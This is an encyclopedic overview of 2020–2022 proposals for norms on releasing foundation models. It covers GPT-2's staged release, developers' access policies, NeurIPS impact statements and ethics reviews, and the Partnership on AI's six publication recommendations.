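# Proposals for community norms and review boards for releasing foundation models, 2020–2022

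## What it means to release a foundation model, and how developers differed by 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proposed shared rules for publishing AI research and releasing large AI models. They included an academic conference, a non-profit partnership, a university research centre and three companies that sold access to language models. Until then, each developer had decided alone who outside the organisation should get a new model, in what form, and how soon.

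Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Two examples are the language models BERT, from Google, which learned by filling in words missing from sentences, and GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 and which learned by predicting the next word of a text. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. A user can adapt a model by training it further on examples of a narrower task (fine-tuning) or by describing the task in ordinary language (prompting). Many products can therefore use one model, and they inherit its flaws. By 2021, Google's search engine already relied partly on BERT.

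In the broad sense, releasing a model means making it, or what is needed to build or use it, available outside the organisation that made it. This includes research access, which lets outside researchers study the model, and deployment, which puts it into use by customers or the public. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a Stanford proposal of May 2022 by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, uses "release" more narrowly to mean only research access and leaves products aside.

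### What a developer can hand over

Liang and colleagues call papers, training code, training data and computing time indirect assets, because an outsider can use them to build a model. The assets they call direct give access to an existing model through its weights, over the internet, or through answers that the developer obtains from it on a researcher's behalf.

A published paper can help other developers build a similar model, though it leaves out much of the labour. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, says it formed in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3 in the open. A full search for good training settings was impractical for its 20-billion-parameter model, so Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, started from the settings in OpenAI's paper and picked a learning rate between those of two GPT-3 models, one smaller and one larger than their own. At Meta, Zhang, Roller and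 colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, set out to match GPT-3 and needed 992 high-end processors. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team changed settings mid-run when training became unstable. They published their logbook because earlier papers had generally omitted such details.

Training code saves an outsider part of this engineering. Training data lets researchers look for private or offensive text and test what happens when they leave some of the data out. Neither helps much in building a large model without enough computing power. A developer cannot recall any of these after publication, and other developers may already have built on them. For example, Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile, a text collection that EleutherAI had made public.

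An outsider who has a model's weights does not need to train it. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reported that running its largest model required 16 processors of an older type. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately, fine-tune it, study its internal workings and remove its safety filters. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is called open release. The weights also need to come with working software. Black and colleagues could not get one public model, Megatron-11B, to run with the code supplied.

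A developer cannot effectively withdraw weights that others have downloaded. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has few ways to see what people do with their copies. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that limiting downloads to approved people helps only somewhat, because a recipient can pass the files on. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

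API access keeps the weights on the developer's computers. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The user sends text over the internet and receives the model's output, and some developers also allow fine-tuning this way. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log requests, limit their number or close the user's account. API access is the most common form of structured access, in which outsiders use a model under controls that the developer sets and can withdraw. Advocates of structured access argue that it permits study while limiting misuse. It can also include access to the weights, if researchers work on them only inside an environment that the developer runs.

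API access can make models harder for researchers to study. OPT-175B did far better than GPT-3 at recognising hateful statements, but Zhang and colleagues could only guess whether safety controls inside OpenAI's API had lowered GPT-3's score. Black and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the sizes of the GPT-3 models they queried, and could not afford to run as many tests on them as on the models they could download.

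In the most restrictive arrangement, the developer runs a researcher's test and sends back the results. The researcher has no ongoing access, so the developer can simply refuse the next request instead of having to revoke anything. But the developer's staff have to do the work, and the researcher cannot explore the model by trying one thing after another.

### GPT-2 and the start of the argument

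The dispute over withholding models began in earnest in February 2019 with OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, which announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, citing the danger of misleading news articles, impersonation and automated abuse or spam. It called the decision an experiment.

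AI researchers were used to sharing trained models, but in 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2. Within a day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with some accusing OpenAI of courting the media. Others defended the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, questioned the near-universal assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

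In May 2019 OpenAI named its plan for GPT-2 "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models in steps, with time after each step to look for harm. The February version had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staging for their own models.

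When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It conceded that it could not know of every threat and that motivated groups could build such models anyway. The result is consistent with both the view that the danger was exaggerated and the view that the delay was useful, and there was no comparison case to show which was right. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI continued to work on the question through a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups.

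### Where developers stood in May 2022

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API without publishing its weights. Over the next two years, other organisations built models of similar or greater size, and by May 2022 their release practices covered most of the range from fully closed to fully open.

| Developer | Large model | What outsiders could get in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX-20B | Weights, code and training data, open to anyone |
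| Meta | OPT-175B | Weights on request, for non-commercial research; smaller versions to download |
| BigScience | BLOOM, still in training | Training logs, with open release to follow |
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | API access for the public in supported countries |
| Microsoft | Turing models | API access for selected academics |
| Google | PaLM | A paper |
| DeepMind | Gopher | A paper |

Liang and colleagues count EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience as favouring broadly open release. EleutherAI went furthest, also releasing snapshots of its model from every thousandth step of training. Its members believed that safety research needed such access and that withholding models would not stop determined abusers. BigScience, a project of over a thousand researchers led by Hugging Face, also aimed to release a multilingual model openly.

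Meta let anyone download the versions of OPT with up to 30 billion parameters, but its staff screened each request for the largest version by hand and gave priority to applicants with publications and an academic or industry-laboratory address. By late July, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested the largest version and 668 entities had received access. Most applicants were apparently still waiting or had been turned down, though one entity may include several applicants.

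OpenAI had been loosening its controls. By March 2022 it had ended the waiting list for its API because, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had grown more confident in its ability to detect misuse. The company reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies rather than the political disinformation it had prepared for. It had not yet published statistics on such incidents. Researchers studying topics of interest to OpenAI, such as bias, could apply for subsidised use.

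Microsoft gave academic teams what it called a private preview of its Turing models and listed nine universities as collaborators. It planned to start with one model and add larger ones in later phases.

Google and DeepMind, which share a parent company, published papers about their largest models but not the models themselves, although Google had earlier made BERT's weights public. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), lists controlled or staged release among the ways to reduce harm after training. Liang and colleagues count a paper as a form of release, because a rich enough organisation might rebuild the model from it, but Solaiman puts Gopher at the "fully closed" end of the scale because nobody outside could access the model. Solaiman's timeline also shows restricted access becoming more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' more powerful models,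 while language models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed towards the open end.

### Access, misuse and the meaning of "binding"

All these arrangements address a conflict between letting outsiders examine a model and preventing harm. A developer cannot foresee everything a foundation model will do when others use it, so outsiders with different languages, disciplines and interests have to examine it for flaws, which requires access. The same access lets someone use the model to cause harm or build a careless product on it.

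Publishing a model, or research on it, often helps both people who study its risks and people who would misuse it. During the staged release of GPT-2, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. The public learned of a real risk, but any extremist group with the weights and some technical skill could use the same method. OpenAI also published a program that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, and acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B had a greater tendency to toxic language than GPT-3. They left this uncorrected in the first release because they wanted researchers to have a replica of GPT-3 to study, and because they judged the technology premature for commercial deployment. Once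 a researcher had the weights, only the licence prevented commercial deployment.

Keeping the weights private reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The people OpenAI caught misusing GPT-3 were using its API, and some attacks, such as getting a model to repeat private text from its training data, require only the ability to send it questions. Researchers also disagreed about who should be held responsible for the results. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of language researchers held professionals responsible for the misuse of systems they had released.

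No standards body existed to settle such matters. Most of the proposals relied instead on community norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that the members of a field uphold without the force of law. A norm may influence people without being binding. From here on, a rule is called binding when someone other than the developer can impose a real penalty for ignoring it, such as a regulator's fine or a funder's decision to stop a grant. A company's promise to stage its releases is not binding, because the company can drop it. The terms that OpenAI or Meta set for users also do not bind the developer, which can change them.

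The main proposals came in this order:

- **2020:** NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to discuss the social impact of their work.
- **2021:** The Partnership on AI publishes six recommendations for the responsible publication of AI research.
- **May 2022:** Liang and colleagues at Stanford propose a review board for research access to foundation models.
- **June 2022:** Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sell access to language models, issue joint guidance on deploying them.
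- **July 2022:** BigScience releases BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain uses.

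## NeurIPS 2020: a conference requires statements of social impact

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, where volunteer reviewers assess each paper and the organisers decide which to accept. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest and received more than 9,400 full papers in 2020. That year its organisers began requiring authors to discuss how their work might affect society.

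### The proposal to use peer review

The requirement closely resembled a proposal that twelve computing researchers had posted online in March 2018. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a later copy of that post, argued that computer scientists habitually described the benefits of their inventions and ignored the harms, as if doctors wrote about treatments without mentioning side effects. It proposed that peer reviewers require every paper and grant application to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors could do this in a short section near the end, with supporting references. As a first test of what was reasonable, the group suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

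Hecht and colleagues answered the objection that nobody can predict how others will use a piece of research. They argued that researchers already made such predictions whenever they promised benefits, and that many harms were easy to foresee, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs. They expected some authors to copy stock phrases from one another, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing.

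They thought a conference should still publish a paper if its reviewers and authors agreed that it would do more harm than good. But universities, they argued, should count a record of such work against a researcher seeking a job or promotion. They were stricter about grants, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research likely to hurt them.

### How the 2020 requirement worked

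NeurIPS told authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the discussion did not apply to them. NeurIPS gave little other official guidance, but it linked to the 2018 proposal and two unofficial guides.

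In its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), NeurIPS asked reviewers whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact and, separately, whether the work raised ethical concerns, for example because it reinforced unfair bias or had injury as a primary purpose. Reviewers with ethical concerns were to explain them but leave the paper's score unchanged. If the area chair supervising the reviewers agreed, specialists could then examine the paper.

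The organisers said they recruited 22 such specialists, in fields including AI policy and fairness, and sent them only papers that had also received strong technical reviews (quoted in the blog Computational Complexity, 2021). Thirteen papers qualified. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data.

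Authors had reason to be unsure how impact statements would affect acceptance. NeurIPS's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its impact statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible if the first concerns the quality of the statement and the second concerns the research itself. But in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) thought the combination could cause confusion. About 9% of submissions had no impact section, and NeurIPS apparently enforced the requirement only for the final versions of accepted papers.

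Rejection by NeurIPS is a setback for an academic, so authors who wanted to publish there had to include a statement, but they faced no comparable penalty for writing a bad one. The requirement also came late in the research process. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors have finished their research by the time they submit a paper, whereas ethics boards and funders can ask for changes before the research begins.

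### What authors wrote

Four studies examined how authors responded. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers through mailing lists, chat groups and social media. Fifty people answered, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. Most of these authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside their team. More than three quarters believed that the statements had not affected decisions on papers, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. When asked what would have helped, 92% of respondents chose examples. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," but some valued being made to reflect on their work.

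The respondents were few and self-selected, so these percentages may differ greatly from those for all authors. But of the four studies, only this one collected authors' accounts of how they prepared their statements, which the finished statements don't contain.

For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read the statements in 35 accepted papers that were online before the conference. Some authors treated any technical improvement as a benefit to society, or thought of harm only in terms of war and mass disaster. Others left ethical questions to the engineers and users who would apply their methods. Some statements were more careful, including one that considered the people who might lose paid work labelling data by hand. The study gives examples of each pattern but no counts, so it does not show how common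 each one was.

Boyarskaya and colleagues suspected that authors overlooked harms because they failed to imagine them, and called for better frameworks to help authors think about who might suffer and how. The survey suggests a simpler explanation, which is that even imaginative authors have little reason to spend more than an hour or two on a statement if they expect nobody to weigh it.

Nanayakkara and colleagues put all the accepted papers in random order and read the first 300 statements, stopping when further ones added little that was new. They then counted the themes:

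| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency, the most common theme on this list, is mainly a technical benefit, and authors did not always explain how it would help anyone outside the field. About a fifth of the statements recommended ways to make the use of AI safer or more effective. Some authors denied that their work could have any negative effect.

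With a random sample of this size, each share should be within about five percentage points of the true figure for all accepted papers. However, a theme counted the same whether it took up a sentence or a page. One researcher did the initial sorting, although all three discussed the categories.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements and measured them by computer, with some sorting by hand. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

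About 10% of papers effectively opted out of the statement. The share was 25% among theory papers and only 2% among applications papers. Most theory papers still included a statement, although NeurIPS had given their authors an easy way to opt out.

Ashurst and colleagues compared how much the statements discussed benefits and harms by counting synonyms. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, against 3.6 for "negative". Words related to "strength" appeared 1.3 times, against 0.6 for "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a medical benefit without using any word on the list. But the result agrees with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading statements, which makes the emphasis on benefits more credible. The dataset covers every accepted paper, so its figures for length have no sampling error, but length is a poor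 guide to quality. The dataset also omits rejected papers, whose statements may have been better or worse.

None of these studies could test whether the requirement changed anyone's research, because there was no comparable group of authors exempt from it. The requirement probably did increase discussion of social effects. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that an earlier study of influential machine-learning papers found that such discussion was extremely rare.

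Like machine-learning researchers, nanoscience researchers found this kind of task hard. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British trial that required nanoscience grant applicants to list their projects' risks. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

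### The checklist and the ethics reviews

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted both more guidance and more freedom in discussing social impact. Percy Liang, one of the four organisers who wrote the post, led the Stanford proposal for a review board a year later.

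Authors now had to complete a checklist that also covered reproducibility and research ethics. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" An author could answer no without risking rejection for it. The organisers told reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms and limitations.

The new question concerned only harms, so authors had less opportunity to advertise benefits. But any discussion now had to fit within the page limit. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, though authors could use the extra page for something else. The studies of 2020 also became harder to repeat, because authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper.

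Ethics review continued on a larger scale in 2021, when NeurIPS recruited 105 specialists and sent them every flagged paper, whatever its technical merit. They could advise the program chairs, who select the papers, but could not reject papers themselves. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds because its authors could not have fixed the problems in time. The chairs accepted eight others conditionally, and all eight eventually met the conditions. A separate track for datasets rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons.

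| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged or reviewed | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 9,400 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 accepted conditionally |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 accepted conditionally |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 flagged | Rejection or conditional acceptance recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | No figure given |

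The 2022 and 2023 totals come from NeurIPS (2023). *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account, gives figures for 2022 that add up to 500 flagged papers and does not report the final outcome for the four dataset papers. The 2020 figure is much lower partly because NeurIPS counted only papers with strong technical reviews.

Flagging was also a poor guide to which papers had problems. As part of a wider experiment in 2021, two separate committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. At least one committee flagged 42 of these, but both flagged only three. When two specialists reviewed a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about a third of cases, and they disagreed in about a quarter. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed, including some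 that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. In 2022, 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical problem.

These judgements were so inconsistent that frequent rejections would have been hard to defend. Bengio and colleagues intended the reviews to educate authors rather than police them, and some authors improved their papers in response.

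ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, based its 2024 guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several conferences on language processing, drew largely on the checklist's 2021 version. The Partnership on AI drew on the 2020 trial when it wrote its recommendations.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The checklist remained compulsory in 2025 and 2026. NeurIPS (2026), in its *Main Track Handbook*, tells authors to consider possible harms and lets them discuss these anywhere in the paper, without requiring a section on broader impacts. The organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. They also require papers to comply with a code of ethics, published in 2023, and can respond to violations by revoking a publication, informing the authors' institutions or imposing sanctions at future conferences.

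In practice, NeurIPS uses these powers much less than its rules allow. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations. In past cases, it invited authors to revise and resubmit their work.

In its current checklist, NeurIPS also asks authors whether they have safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines and restrictions on access. Authors may answer no if they justify it, and NeurIPS asks only for "a best faith effort".

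NeurIPS also wants other researchers to be able to check results. If a paper's main contribution is a new model, they should have some way to use or rebuild it. Access limited to registered users is enough, so a developer can satisfy both demands through an API.

### Why this did not govern model release

A conference controls only its own programme. A developer can put a model online without writing a paper, or publish the paper on its own website, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. NeurIPS also allows authors to post their papers publicly before and during review. Hecht and colleagues noticed this gap in 2018 and hoped that technology journalists would question companies about products and unreviewed papers as reviewers would question academics, though journalists can embarrass a company but cannot stop a release.

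NeurIPS had little control over the release of GPT-3. Papers were due on June 5, 2020, and decisions were scheduled for September 25, by which time OpenAI had already made the model available through its API. The GPT-3 paper contained the most extensive impact statement of the year and won one of the conference's best paper awards, but OpenAI could have kept selling access to the model even if NeurIPS had rejected the paper.

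## The Partnership on AI's six recommendations for publishing AI research

NeurIPS made rules only for its own conference. The Partnership on AI gave broader advice in its 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals across the field.

### The Partnership and its members

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership in September 2016 to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices (Parloff, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, 2016). By 2023 it had more than 100 members, including universities, charities and media organisations (Partnership on AI, *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, 2023).

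*Transparency and Governance* explains how the Partnership on AI tries to stay independent of the companies that fund it. Companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of seats on the board. The board approves new members and the overall research strategy, but directors do not decide what individual projects recommend. A founding company should therefore be unable to veto advice that would cost it money.

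These rules limit the members' power over the Partnership but give it little means of enforcing its recommendations. Member companies make an annual contribution, and the rules mention no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member, writing in its letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, while the Partnership sought agreement among members with opposing views.

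### The consultations of 2019 and 2020

The project on publication norms began during the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI co-hosted an early discussion, and its 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* says some member organisations were already trying out processes based on the project.

On its project page, the Partnership on AI compared AI with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before telling the public. This is harder in AI. For example, a method for making realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can repair. The Partnership also described two risks for careful researchers who act alone, both of which shared norms would reduce. A competitor might launch a similar system while they are still working on safeguards, or a conference that requires authors to publish all their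 data might reject their paper.

On May 13 and 20, 2020, the Partnership held two public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) made six recommendations of its own:

- Create tools, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, for deciding what to publish.
- Allow longer papers, so that authors can include negative results.
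- Build a network of peers who assess research from the viewpoints of different social groups.
- Require impact statements at all conferences and journals.
- Require researchers to publish the results and social effects they expect before they begin.
- Change peer review so that riskier papers face stricter requirements.

For the last of these, the institute sketched a scoring system. Each risk on a standard list would have a weight, *w*, for the severity of its consequences. Each reviewer would give it a score, *s*, from 0 to 5 for how likely it was, multiply the two numbers and add up the results. With *n* reviewers, the paper's average risk would be:

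*R* = (1/*n*) × the sum of *w* × *s* over all risks and all reviewers

If *R* exceeded a threshold, the publisher could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions. The institute did not propose weights or a threshold, though these would largely determine the outcome. Adding the risks together also lets minor harms outweigh a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a weight of 10 and a minor harm a weight of 2, an unlikely catastrophe scored at 1 counts as much as a near-certain minor harm scored at 5.

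The institute considered whether strict norms would create a "black market" for rejected research. It thought this unlikely because researchers need reputable publications to advance their careers. This argument is more convincing for academics than for companies, which can publish on their own websites. The institute also feared that companies would use responsible release as an excuse to suppress inconvenient findings, and that publishers would treat marginalised researchers unfairly. It suggested publishing a list of rejected papers with the reasons for each decision. The list could expose bias, but could also show malicious readers which papers to look for.

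The Partnership held further consultations, including a workshop at NeurIPS 2020. The Partnership on AI (2021) told the US government that more than 30 people contributed to the white paper. They included employees of Google, Microsoft, Facebook, OpenAI and DeepMind. The white paper states that it does not represent the views of any member, so none of these companies had agreed to follow it.

### What the Partnership asked of each group

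The white paper concerns "downstream consequences", the eventual effects on society of using or misusing research. The Partnership on AI defined publication to include preprints, blog posts and open-source code, so its advice also applied to work that never went through a conference.

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report additional information in papers. 2. Make it normal to discuss downstream consequences. |
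| Research leaders | 3. Review consequences earlier. 4. Commend researchers who identify harmful ones. |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Judge how well authors engage with consequences. 6. Set up a separate review of risk. |

The additional information includes how large an advance the researchers claim and what uses they intend. For example, researchers who develop a method for altering faces in video could mention film effects as a legitimate use and point to ways of detecting fakes. Researchers should also discuss downstream consequences and report how much computing the work required. The computing figure helps others repeat the research, estimate its environmental impact and judge how many people could copy a harmful capability.

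The Partnership suggested that researchers make such discussion normal by holding seminars on the consequences of their work and talking to colleagues in other disciplines. It also suggested design fiction, in which people invent future products or situations to explore what a technology might do.

The Partnership recommended that managers and senior academics discuss a project's potential consequences while it was still an idea and easy to change. They could set up a formal approval process or just have regular conversations, with closer review for research that had high-stakes uses or greatly advanced the field. The Partnership preferred this to relying on institutional review boards, which mainly protect study participants, but acknowledged that its lighter process would be less rigorous.

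Researchers may not disclose risks because they fear losing a grant, having a paper rejected or letting a rival publish first while reviewers deliberate. The Partnership therefore wanted leaders to praise researchers who disclosed them. Praise may improve a researcher's standing inside an organisation, but it does not replace a lost grant.

### Why the two reviews are separate

The Partnership on AI wanted a paper's original reflection to be proportional to its contribution. All research on more accurate facial recognition carries some risk of abusive surveillance, and readers learn little if every paper repeats this. Researchers who make a small improvement could cite an earlier discussion and focus on what their own work changes. Those who make a breakthrough or develop a new application should write more, because there may be no earlier discussion to cite.

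The size of a paper's contribution is an imperfect guide to its danger. The Partnership conceded that a small improvement could make a harmful technology good enough for widespread use. It left such cases to the separate risk review, because the harms would already be familiar and listing them again would add little. It also recognized that authors might understate their contribution to avoid writing a few extra paragraphs, but conferences select papers partly for novelty, so doing so would risk rejection.

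Under the fifth recommendation, ordinary peer reviewers judge how well authors discuss the consequences of their research, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A poor discussion counts against the paper. Under the sixth, a panel of experts from several disciplines considers whether the research is too dangerous to publish in full.

One reason for this division is that a machine-learning specialist can tell whether authors have considered an obvious problem but may know little about fraud or policing. The other is that authors would be tempted to hide a serious risk if describing it could get their paper rejected. The Partnership therefore warned the panel not to rely only on the risks that authors reported.

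This arrangement reduces the temptation to understate possible misuse but doesn't remove it, because a frank description may still draw the panel's attention to a paper it would otherwise have missed. However, the Partnership wanted a weak discussion to affect the reviewers' assessment, which would give authors more reason to take the discussion seriously than they had at NeurIPS in 2020.

### Two invented papers

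Suppose a university team makes an existing translation model 1% more accurate by adjusting its training. In their paper, they describe this as a small improvement and report the computing they used. They cite an earlier paper on the dangers of mistranslation in hospitals and courts, and add a sentence about the languages in which their version still makes serious errors. Peer reviewers check that the citation is relevant. Nobody flags the paper, and the conference publishes it in full.

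Suppose a company team finds a way to imitate anyone's voice from three seconds of speech, when earlier methods needed an hour. The team hopes to help patients who have lost their voices but realises that criminals could impersonate people's relatives over the phone. If their manager had asked about misuse at the start, they could have developed a detector for imitated speech alongside the method. Peer reviewers praise the paper's frank discussion and technical work, then flag it for the risk panel.

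The panel looks for a way to publish the paper without making fraud much easier. The Partnership mentions three possible measures, which might work as follows:

| Measure | What the authors could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Publish the results but leave out the settings that make three seconds of speech sufficient | Other researchers cannot fully check the method |
| Staged release | First offer a version limited to a few consenting speakers, then a general one once detectors are ready | A rival may release a similar system sooner |
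| Restricted code | Give the code only to vetted researchers, such as those who build detectors | Vetting takes work, and recipients can pass the code on |

The panel can use the computing figure to decide what to restrict. If training takes one day on a single processor, anyone who understands the method can repeat it, so restricting the code would achieve little unless the researchers also redacted the paper. If training needs a thousand processors, restricting access to the trained model would be a greater obstacle.

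The Partnership on AI listed other options on its project page, including timed release, in which authors announce a publication date in advance. Banks could use the delay to stop verifying customers' identities by voice. If no measure reduced the risk enough, the conference could reject the paper.

### Risks of following the advice

The Partnership on AI devoted a chapter to how its recommendations could do harm. Following them would take time from researchers already rushing to meet deadlines and from overworked reviewers. The Partnership proposed a database of experts that conferences and laboratories could consult. The database would make reviewers easier to find, but they would not be paid, and the Partnership acknowledged that some experts outside academia might be unable to take the time without pay.

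Researchers might also resent the process if reviews were slow, decisions seemed arbitrary or authors could satisfy the rules with empty phrases. The Partnership wanted publishers to provide guidance and sample statements, which most respondents to the 2020 survey about NeurIPS had also requested.

Researchers might also complete a review and wrongly conclude that they had found every important risk. The Partnership proposed that they keep reconsidering the consequences as a project developed. Its third recommendation supports this, but most of the white paper is about the point of publication, and none of the six recommendations provides for a review afterwards.

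The Partnership relied mainly on the separate risk panel to address concealment. But a company might also write at length about minor problems to distract readers from risks in its main business, and an outside panel may not know enough about the company to notice. An honest discussion could also give criminals ideas. In such cases, the Partnership suggested that authors submit the full discussion to reviewers and remove the sensitive parts before publication.

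The Partnership also anticipated the objection that the process would make science less open. It said that researchers should publish most work as widely as possible and use redaction and staged release only in rare cases. It admitted that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding something for safety or to protect a trade secret. It suggested that authors might disclose any changes their employers had made to a paper, but did not know how anyone would enforce this.

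Even honest reviewers may disagree about which risks are acceptable, especially across cultures. The Partnership recommended using international human rights law as a common reference and having more discussion at conferences. It also proposed sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do in their laboratories. Research might rank higher if it allowed the impersonation of humans or made some activity possible on a far larger scale. Without agreed levels, each conference would have to decide for itself which papers to send to the panel. The Partnership encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the US biosecurity board, though it questioned how effective that board had been.

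The white paper largely leaves out products. The Partnership recognised that AI developers often draw no clear line between publishing research and deploying a product, and that AI lacked the safety standards of industries such as aviation. It encouraged companies to develop common protocols for deployment but did not write any, so a company could follow all six recommendations and still sell access to a model on any terms it chose.

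### Who took up the recommendations

The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* endorsed the recommendations in an editorial soon after they appeared. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) describes how the journal also began asking for statements on ethics and social impact, but only from papers that involve identifying or detecting people or groups, including work with behavioural and socio-economic data. The Partnership had wanted researchers to consider consequences in all their papers, so a study of a general language model could fall under the white paper's advice but outside the journal's policy. The endorsement was not entirely independent, because Liesbeth Venema of the journal had contributed to the white paper.

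The clearest example involving a foundation model is Meta AI's release of OPT-175B in May 2022. Meta cited the Partnership's guidelines, along with advice from a US standards agency, as its reason for publishing its development notes and computing figures. Susan Zhang, one of the lead researchers, said in the Partnership's *Recommendations in Practice* that the team had been "fortunate to have PAI's thoughtful recommendations".

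Meta was a founding member of the Partnership and had taken part in the consultations. It also wanted to promote open science, so it might have published much of this material anyway. The case shows that a large developer found the advice on disclosure useful, but it provides less evidence about the separate risk review, which the Partnership had designed for conferences and journals.

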